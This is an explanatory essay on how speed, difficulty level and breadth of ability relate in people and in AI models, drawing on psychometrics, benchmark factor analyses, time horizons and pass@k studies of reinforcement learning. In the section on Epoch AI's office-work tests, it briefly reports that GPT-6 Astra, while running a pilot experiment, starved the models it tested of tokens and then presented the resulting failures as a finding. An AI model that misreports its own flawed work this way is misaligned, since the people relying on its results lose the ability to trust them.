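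*How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023) uses a method that needs only one version of the test. Its 200 participants, aged 17 to 30, took a reasoning test in four parts, with three or four minutes for each. They then did the Hick task, taking an average of 263 milliseconds with one square, 321 with two and 402 with four. People who run out of time miss the questions at the end, so the researchers fitted a statistical model with one quantity that affects every question equally and another that affects only the later questions, with an effect that grows towards the end. They interpret the first quantity as reasoning and the second as the effect of the time limit.

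Reaction time correlated at −0.42 with reasoning before this separation and at −0.32 after it. Borter and colleagues call the drop slight, but the overlap fell from about 18 to 10 percent, which is nearly as large a proportional drop as Wilhelm and Schulze found. A sample of 200 is too small to measure such a difference precisely.

The researchers also split each person's reaction time into a basic part, which did not depend on the number of squares, and a part that grew with it. The table shows how each part correlated with the two quantities from the reasoning test.

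| Part of the reaction time | Reasoning | Effect of the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| Growing with the number of squares | −0.48 | −0.02 |

Basic reaction time probably reflects how quickly people see the sign and press the key, and perhaps how alert they are. Faster basic reactions helped people get through more questions but had almost nothing to do with how well they reasoned. The extra time needed to choose among several squares was related to how well people reasoned, but had little to do with how many questions they got through. Time limits therefore inflate the link between reasoning and speed mainly when the measure of speed is very simple.

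Borter and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or learning during the test could also affect later questions more than earlier ones, so the model may not perfectly isolate the effect of the time limit. Their participants had an average IQ of 110, and a more varied group might give different results. In an earlier experiment they describe, half the participants took intelligence tests with a time limit and half without. It found no inflation of the link between test scores and reaction time, which was slightly, though not significantly, stronger without the limit.

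### When abler people take longer

In the results so far, more able people have been faster or at least no slower. This pattern often changes when testers measure speed by how long people spend on the test itself. Van der Linden (2009) lists correlations between ability and speed from several tests, all calculated with his model, which adjusts for how much time each question requires.

| Test | Correlation between ability and speed |
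|---|---|
| US accountancy examination | 0.30 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic test for US military recruits | 0.04 |
| Quantitative part of a business school admission test | −0.25 |
| Natural World Assessment Test | −0.65 |

On the last two tests, the more able people worked more slowly. Van der Linden suggests that they manage their time better, hurrying to finish when the limit is tight and slowing down when there is plenty of time. If he is right, the correlation between ability and speed depends on the time limit as well as on the people.

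Tests without a time limit partly support this explanation. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* reports that, in three tests Thissen analysed, the correlation between ability and slowness was 0.94 on the pattern puzzles of Progressive Matrices, 0.68 on verbal analogies and −0.03 on a spatial test. The matrix test was fairly easy, so a high score may largely have reflected a willingness to take time over it. Partchev, De Boeck and Steyer found almost no correlation between speed and level on an analogies test that allowed three minutes per question. The result can therefore differ between tests even when the questions are similar and people have plenty of time.

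Differences in effort can produce the same pattern. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* describes 4,527 applicants to German medical schools who took four untimed practice tests online. On at least one test, 1,603 applicants averaged less than six seconds per question and got nothing right. They had probably clicked through to see what the questions looked like. The researchers removed them, along with a few hundred others. If these applicants had stayed in the data, they would have appeared very fast and very low in ability, and slowness would have looked like a sign of ability.

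Among the remaining 2,640 applicants, quick answers were generally more likely to be right than slow ones, but the reverse was true when a question was hard for the person attempting it. Someone who knows how to solve an easy problem answers quickly and correctly, and a slow answer suggests confusion. On a hard problem, a quick answer is more likely to be a guess, and people who keep working have a better chance. The pattern was much the same in ten separate subsamples, though its strength varied between kinds of test. A tester who moved from easy questions to hard ones could therefore find a different relation between speed and success in the same people.

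In an experiment in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, people who knew about a time limit sped up from the first question, and by more than they needed to, even when everyone had enough time to finish comfortably. Time pressure lowered accuracy by 0.35 standard deviations, which would put an average person under pressure at about the 36th percentile of people without it. The most able people shortened their times most, as van der Linden's explanation predicts, but their estimated ability fell no more than anyone else's.

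## Whether the three go together in AI systems

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a single factor can explain half or more of the differences between their scores. Much of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones and small models with large ones. Leading models released within weeks of each other can have almost the same overall score but clearly different strengths. Speed is less closely related to scores. Newer models are often both faster and better than the ones they replace, but the same model usually scores higher when it has more time to work.

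### One factor behind many benchmarks

Epoch AI measured how similarly benchmarks rank AI models. It kept only benchmarks that shared at least five tested models with every other benchmark in the set, which left 15 or 17 (its article gives both numbers). The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. At that correlation, if scores follow bell curves, two random models would rank in the same order on both benchmarks about 77% of the time. The median was only slightly higher for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68).

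Researchers can summarise a table of scores with principal component analysis. This method adds up each model's weighted benchmark scores, with the weights set so that the total, called the first component, captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. If every benchmark spaced the models identically, the first component would capture all of the variation.

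In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. He cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who used far more models and found a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

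| Who was tested | Tests | Share of variation captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 benchmarks | about 66% |
| Models with eight or more scores (Epoch AI) | Benchmarks since 2023 | about 50% |
| People, in typical studies | Mental tests | 40–60% |

Krakauer's five benchmarks are all written questions, whereas Epoch AI's set also includes games, computer-aided design and operating a computer. The more varied the set, the more differences between models a single factor can fail to capture. Epoch AI also filled many gaps in its table with estimates based on the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

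Most of the other half of the variation looked like noise. When Epoch AI ran the same analysis on random numbers laid out in the same way, the components after the second were no larger in the real data than in the random data. The first component had a positive weight on every benchmark, and the weights were fairly even, so it is close to a plain average. The best argument for using one number is therefore that someone who knows only a model's position on this component can predict most of the model's results fairly well.

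These analyses test whether ability in one subject goes with ability in another. They don't directly test whether height goes with range, because each benchmark's percentage mixes the two, and they don't include speed.

### Models of different dates and sizes

A single factor can look very strong even if models released at the same time have opposite strengths and weaknesses. In an invented example, two companies each release one model a year, one concentrating on mathematics and the other on coding.

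| Model | Mathematics score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, mathematics company | 30 | 20 |
| Year 1, coding company | 20 | 30 |
| Year 2, mathematics company | 60 | 50 |
| Year 2, coding company | 50 | 60 |
| Year 3, mathematics company | 90 | 80 |
| Year 3, coding company | 80 | 90 |

In every year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. Across all six models, though, the two scores correlate at 0.92, and the first component captures 96 percent of the variation. That component mostly reflects which year a model comes from, so it would not help a customer choose between the two models of year 3.

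Benchmarks differ in how many years of models they cover. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models understand long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI says this helps explain why some benchmarks correlate highly with others even though current models differ on them.

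Size has the same effect as date. A company can release a small, a medium and a large model on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at everything. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, size predicts the scores of language models so well that the usual factor analyses produce a dominant general factor that seems to be a stand-in for size. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which size affects a set of separate capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. When fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, it matched the data better than the usual analysis, and the general factor disappeared. That factor still reflects a real pattern, since larger models are better at most things, but it may describe a model's size rather than a single ability inside it.

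Some of the differences in a ranking come from the tests themselves. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and concluded that its aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise.

Krakauer tried to reduce the effect of dates by dividing his models into four periods and repeating the analysis within each, using four benchmarks.

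| Period | Models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall after early 2024 as growing specialisation, with reasoning models pulling ahead on problems that need a long search. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With only four models and four benchmarks, random numbers would also give the first component roughly 60 percent on average. The newest models also scored close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, so chance accounted for more of the remaining differences. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

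The 92 percent isn't conclusive in the other direction either, because models from a narrow range of dates can still differ widely in overall ability. The second period lasted only 13 months, but it included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with complete results.

### Why one factor appears

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so companies work on all of them at once. Either would produce benchmark scores that rise together.

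The second component in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent explanation. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all made by Anthropic, while GPT-5 scored at the opposite end. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and carry out tasks independently, and these models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics as well. Epoch AI calls the component only borderline significant. It considers the money that companies spend on training data for particular industries stronger evidence, because they would have less need for such data if an improvement in one area spread to all the others.

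A benchmark unlike anything the models had trained on could help to decide between the two explanations. If their scores on it still followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unlike the training data.

Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. Krakauer contrasts Spearman's general factor with a theory that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, in which each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. Thomson's idea has an obvious mechanism in language models, since they all train on much the same text from the internet.

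More recent models also have similar total scores but different profiles. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports these values on the Epoch Capabilities Index and two of its specialised versions.

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. It leads by two points overall but trails by three in software engineering, and the overall lead is so small that it could disappear when Epoch AI updates its estimates. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166.

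### When capability and generality part

Factor analysis needs many test-takers, so it can't show whether a particular system has gaps below its height. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing capability, the area under a success curve, with generality, which is how sharply the curve falls. They applied both measures to people, other animals and the AI systems of the time.

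In one test, a person and a computer program each tried to continue 25 series of letters. The program had the higher capability, but its success rate jumped up and down as the problems got harder. The person's success rate fell more steadily, so the person had the higher generality.

Another test, which pooled 140 experiments, had the opposite result. People and simple learning programs had to discover by trial and error which actions brought a reward. The two groups had similar capability, but the programs were more general than the people. So the gaps in the letter program were not inherent to machines.

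The second comparison has a weakness, however, because pooling can make a group look less general than its members. Suppose half of a group solves everything up to difficulty 2 and the other half solves everything up to difficulty 4. Each member has infinite generality, but the group's curve drops in two steps, which gives it a spread of 1 and a generality of 1. If the people in the experiment differed from one another more than the programs did, pooling alone could explain the result.

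Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also tested Spearman's hypothesis that the general factor is weaker in more able groups. They rarely found that generality levelled off in highly capable groups. They explain why capability and generality might often go together in animals. If easy and hard situations are equally common and bring equal rewards, a species that can handle two easy situations will do better than one that can handle only a single hard one. A species with a limited brain should therefore handle the easy situations first.

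An AI company may earn more from a model that solves hard programming problems than from one that never miscounts mugs in a picture, so it may train for the hard task and not the easy one. The 2021 experiments show that a system's height doesn't guarantee range at the levels below it, but they used programs far simpler than today's models, so they can't show how often such gaps occur now.

### Time horizons in different fields

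A single AI model can have very different heights in different fields. In July 2025, METR used results from nine benchmarks to compare time horizons across fields. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. For many of the benchmarks, METR had only an overall percentage score, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

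| Field | Horizon of the best models, 2025 | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | about 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving cars (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

A system that could complete two-hour programming tasks might therefore have managed only one to three minutes of ordinary computer use. At a doubling time of four months, closing a fiftyfold gap takes about 23 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was roughly two years behind.

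One weak skill can lower the height of a whole field. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75 percent of the failures it examined. A model may know how to fill in a spreadsheet and still fail because it clicks next to the cell. METR notes that inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the underlying text of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it.

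These horizons are rough because METR had to estimate many of the human times, and some horizons are longer than the longest task in their benchmark or shorter than the shortest. A 20 percent difference between two fields would not be meaningful, but such errors are unlikely to produce a fiftyfold gap. On its current time horizons page, METR still expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

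The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured horizons for cybersecurity, in tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a stricter standard of 80 percent success. The horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend. AISI calculates that METR's results for software imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The horizons in these two related fields are thus growing at nearly the same rate, as one would expect if there were a general factor.

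Computer use has improved a great deal, but models' results are still uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solves 98 percent of the hardest set of FrontierMath problems and scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a later version of the computer-use test. The two benchmarks don't share a scale of difficulty, but far more people can operate a computer than can solve research-level mathematics, so the order of difficulty for the model is clearly different from the order for humans.

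### A gap of 17 points on real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave 11 tasks to six models. Each task has a list of requirements by which Epoch AI would judge an employee's work, and a model's score is the share it meets (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65 percent. Epoch AI would hand over a task only to a model that met every requirement.

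In the next round, two models that roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index scored differently. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

If height means the hardest task a model can do to that standard, the two models tie, because neither can do even the easiest task. The tie is partly a result of how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It had earlier removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

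Treating each requirement as a small task gives more information, but the average still can't distinguish height from range. Fable 5.2 may meet hard requirements that GPT-6.2 Astra never meets, or it may meet more requirements at a difficulty where both sometimes succeed. Hong and colleagues warn that a model may get most of its points from easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

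Another test of professional work makes a general difference in height unlikely. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. If Fable 5.2 could do harder work of every kind, it should have led on this test too.

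The gap therefore probably reflects the kind of work more than height or range at one level. Many of Epoch AI's tasks call for judgment, such as deciding which finding matters or what to leave out of a chart. In the October round, models did worse on these tasks than on clearly defined ones such as coding and data analysis. A model with somewhat better judgment would gain points throughout a test like Epoch AI's, but few on benchmarks where every question has one checkable answer.

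This conclusion is tentative because there are so few tasks. On 11 tasks, two models could differ by 17 points on average if they tied on nine and were about 94 points apart on the other two. The scores for each task and each requirement, with a rating of how hard each requirement is for people, would show whether that happened.

### Jagged performance

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how a model can do one task very well and fail at another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

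Gans, an economist, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks that the model can do correctly, and between them it has to guess from the nearest ones. Suppose spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends only a fifth of the distance on short spans and four fifths on long ones:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

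A cautious person who accepts spans of up to 6 metres might cross after hearing that the average is 5, but should refuse given what they will actually experience. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the pylons stand at random positions, the span containing a randomly chosen point is on average twice as long as the average span.

In the full model, the correct answer changes unpredictably from one task to the next. The uncertainty of the model's guess at task x, between known tasks a and b, is

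σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

It is zero at each pylon and largest halfway between them, where it reaches 0.5 for a 2-metre span and 2 for an 8-metre span.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker's average falls from 6.8 to 3.4 metres, but four fifths of the distance is still on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why larger models still fail in surprising ways even as their average scores rise. Someone who can see the pylons is much better off, because they can use the model on the short spans and do the rest themselves, even before it is good enough to trust everywhere.

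Whether Gans's warning about benchmarks applies depends on how the questions are chosen. If a benchmark gives each span equal weight, its average will be 5 metres, which makes the model look more reliable than it is. If the questions are a random sample of the tasks people bring, most will fall on the long spans and the average will be correct, though it won't show where those spans are.

Uneven knowledge is only one possible cause. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks on an artificial game whose correct answers he could calculate exactly. Each round shows a board with a few fractions. A hidden switch turns on if one of the totals is 2 or more, turns off if it is 1 or less, and otherwise stays as it is. The network has to predict the probabilities for the next board, which depend on the switch.

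The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set. But on sequences he designed to test their memory, the worst predictions were about 0.25 away from the correct probabilities. That is the whole difference between the probabilities with the switch on and off, so in those cases a network did as badly as if it had the switch in the wrong position. The networks also tended to misread boards with totals close to 1 or 2, where a small mistake in addition changes the answer.

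Supplying the exact totals removed most of these misreadings, but the benefit depended on the format. The networks misread at most 2 boards when each total was marked as a separate category, and between 10 and 317 when the same totals were given as ordinary numbers. Some wrong predictions remained even with exact totals. Faulty intermediate steps can therefore explain part of a network's jaggedness, at least in a game this simple. Nobody has yet shown that the same explanation holds for large language models.

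The weaknesses of the best current models now appear in more demanding work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says its remaining unevenness is harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts. Epoch AI's November test gives some idea of this unevenness. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

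### Speed and height across models

In AI systems, as in people, the link between speed and height depends on whether a tester compares several systems or one system at several settings. A single model usually does better with more time. AISI normally limits each cybersecurity task to 2.5 million tokens, which it says understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. In simulated attacks on a company network, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

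Models tend to score higher at slower settings, as o3 did on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but only on tasks they don't already solve. Extra time could not have improved GPT-5.5's results on the first five tasks.

Comparing models gives a different result, because a newer model can be both faster and better than an older one. The first row of this table comes from OpenAI's own measurements, and the rest from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

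| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Time or tokens used by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | about 40 minutes per task instead of 75 |
| Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 | one third of the tokens |
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 | fewer tokens |

According to METR, AI agents are also faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and look up less information.

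The highest-scoring model is not necessarily fast, however. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports Artificial Analysis's measurements of Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Intelligence Index with a score of 65. The model took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54 per task, and it produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. O'Shei concludes that it suits work that can run overnight better than work where someone is waiting for the answer.

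These comparisons don't give a single correlation like the 0.47 that Hunsicker found between speed and height in people. To compare many models, a tester would first have to choose how much thinking to allow each one. If every model ran at its highest setting, the most able models might look slow because they had been told to think the longest. Giving them all the same token limit would make some fail tasks that they could do with more tokens.

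Customers can also buy speed separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 runs two and a half times as fast for double the price. At that speed, the average task would take 18 minutes instead of 45 and cost about $53, if producing tokens accounted for all of the time. The chart would then show a much faster system at the same height, although the model had not changed.

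## Whether speed or numbers can make up for height

A customer can pay to run a model faster, or use a second model for tasks the first one fails. Thorndike and colleagues argued that height has no such substitute and therefore matters far more than range or speed. Extra workers can supply missing range or speed, but if nobody can do tasks at a certain level, those tasks stay undone.

Suppose an employer needs 144 tasks done at one level, and the best available person can do only 72 of them. The employer can hire one person who can do 45 of the rest and another who can do the remaining 27. Similarly, if the employer needs 20 tasks done per minute and the best person does 10, five ordinary people who each do two a minute can make up the difference. Thorndike and colleagues add that it would be wiser to hire ten ordinary people and save the best person for tasks far above that level.

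They also appeal to common sense. People rate Louis Pasteur far above the most widely competent family doctor, and they don't judge John Milton by how quickly he could write bad verse. A mind from Mars that could learn to prevent war as easily as Edward Jenner learned to prevent smallpox would be cheap at a million dollars a day. These examples show that people prize great height, but perhaps partly because it is rare. The hiring example is the better argument, although it works only for some kinds of task and helper.

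### When helpers cannot fill the gap

The hiring example measures speed in tasks per minute, whereas Thorndike defines speed as the time a person takes to do a given task. The best person takes six seconds per task and an ordinary person takes 30. Five ordinary people together match the best person's ten tasks a minute, but each task still takes 30 seconds.

Being slower at each task makes no difference if the tasks are separate, because more people can share them. But speed is as hard to replace as height when the work is urgent or each task needs the answer to the one before. The best person finishes a chain of 20 such tasks in two minutes, while ordinary people need ten minutes no matter how many of them there are. And if someone needs a single answer within ten seconds, ordinary people can't provide it.

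The example about range assumes that the helpers can do the tasks that the best person can't. Suppose each person can do a random half of the 144 tasks. The first does 72, the second adds about 36 and the third about 18, so five people leave only four or five undone. But if everyone fails the same 72, hiring more people doesn't get any more tasks done. AI models can also fail the same tasks. In Humanity's First Exam, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant of a spatial puzzle. Copies of a single model are even less help, because they all have the same gaps.

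Thorndike and colleagues could reply that, by their definition, a task everyone fails is harder than a task half the group can do. The 72 missing tasks would then belong to a higher level, and the employer would lack height after all. This reply saves the argument only by counting any gap that helpers can't fill as a gap in height.

### How much follows from the definition

Thorndike and colleagues define difficulty assuming that people have so much time that having more would not lead to more successes. Someone who fails a task in an hour but would solve it in a week is slow, but the task is within their height. Working faster wouldn't help someone who would fail the task however long they had. So, by definition, speed can't replace height for one person working alone.

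In Thorndike and colleagues' definition, ample time must not be so long that the person changes appreciably through growth or training. A student who could solve a calculus problem only after a year's study lacks the height today, though an employer who can wait a year may not care. A student who learned ten times as fast would gain that height in about five weeks, so speed can lead to height through learning.

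The definition also doesn't settle what groups can do, because it counts people who succeed alone. A group may be able to do something that none of its members could do alone. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but a roomful of schoolchildren with pencils can do it in easy steps, by multiplying single digits and adding up the results. But someone first had to invent long multiplication, and that took more height than using it does.

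### Three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could greatly exceed human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on them, summarises all three. The table adds, from the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, that the third form is at least as fast as a typical human mind.

| Form | What it is | Closest idea in Thorndike |
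|---|---|---|
| Speed superintelligence | A system that does what a human mind can do, but much faster | Speed |
| Collective superintelligence | Many smaller intellects working together, especially on tasks that can be split up | Hiring more workers |
| Quality superintelligence | A system at least as fast as a human mind that can do intellectual tasks people can't do in practice | Height |

Bostrom says these forms differ in "direct reach", because each is especially good at different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a very large group of human-level researchers might design a system of higher quality and leave the hardest tasks to it.

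This claim is compatible with the hiring example, which concerns what the available workers can do now. It weakens the conclusion that height is irreplaceable, since speed and numbers might create the missing height. But it holds only if no step requires height that the workers lack. If designing a better mind is above everyone's level, more designers will not be enough. Even if the claim is true, "eventually" may be too late for work with a deadline.

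*Superintelligence 5* argues that speed is usually a better substitute for height than numbers are. Someone who thought ten times as fast could find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at the same time would find it only a little sooner than one. A group also has to divide the work and spend time communicating. Its main advantage is that its members may have different knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

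In the discussion below the guide, one reader used the history of science to argue that numbers help very little. By this reader's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so total output would have stayed roughly constant. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that early experiments needed little more than a sheet and a few wires, while publishable ones soon required a clean stack of several layers. If problems have become harder, constant output could mean that numbers helped a great deal. The count fits either explanation, and it depends on which discoveries someone chose to list.

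### Many tries at the same task

AI models allow a more direct test of whether numbers can replace height, because a tester can give the same model the same task hundreds of times. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds pass@k. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that all 50 tries fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@50, is therefore about 92 percent.

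| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 50 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To estimate pass@k, testers run n tries, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that k tries picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. If four of ten tries are correct, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is two thirds.

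An average over many tasks can't show how much repetition will help. If a model scores 5 percent on a benchmark because it has a 5 percent chance on every task, 50 tries at each task will raise its score to 92 percent. If it always solves the same few tasks, more tries won't raise its score.

Pass@k counts a task as solved even if 49 of the 50 answers are wrong. To benefit from the one right answer, a user needs a checker that can pick it out, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Without a checker, the user could take the most common answer, but this fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

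A slightly unreliable checker can make repetition nearly useless on hard tasks. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also 1 percent of wrong ones. If the model has a 5 percent chance of being right on each try, 10,000 tries produce 500 right answers. The checker accepts those and 95 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 84 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the checker accepts 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 9 percent of the time. More tries would produce more accepted answers, but each would be no more likely to be right.

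Repeated tries can make up for a lack of height only on tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. Even then, the gains may be modest. With 1,024 attempts at each ARC-AGI puzzle instead of six, o3 still failed to solve an eighth of them.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers have used pass@k to study whether reinforcement learning raises a model's height or only makes the model more consistent. In the training they study, a model tries problems whose answers a program can check, and it becomes more likely to write solutions like the successful ones and less likely to write solutions like the failures. The model before this training is called the base model.

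Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the training made models much better on one try but slightly worse over many tries. This table shows the percentage of competition mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
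|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model solves far more problems on the first try, but the base model solves more when both get enough tries. Another trained model, given repeated tries, solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Its base model solved 23, including those 19. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and that the model loses a few rare solutions.

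*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the first half of that conclusion. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. The paper also found a modest gain in reasoning after longer training, on top of a much larger gain from presenting answers in the expected format.

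One objection is that a base model given many tries can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a try only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that standard, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which had many physics problems.

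Guessing probably explains some of the base model's success on AIME, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Wen and colleagues used a small AI model to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the results by hand, but they acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

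Another reply is that the total doesn't show gains and losses separately. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed 976 problems not used in training. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 tries. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the other 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Some of these changes are luck, since a model that rarely solves a problem may solve it once in one set of 256 tries and never in the next. A model whose ability had not changed would get five successes in one set and none in the other only about 3 percent of the time. Only three of the 38 gains involved five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses, so the evidence for losses is much stronger.

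Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already sometimes solve. A model typically tries each training problem eight times per round. If it succeeds even once, its chance per try is probably high enough that 256 tries would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem can make the model more consistent, but it can't raise pass@256, and it may crowd out rarer approaches that other problems need. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

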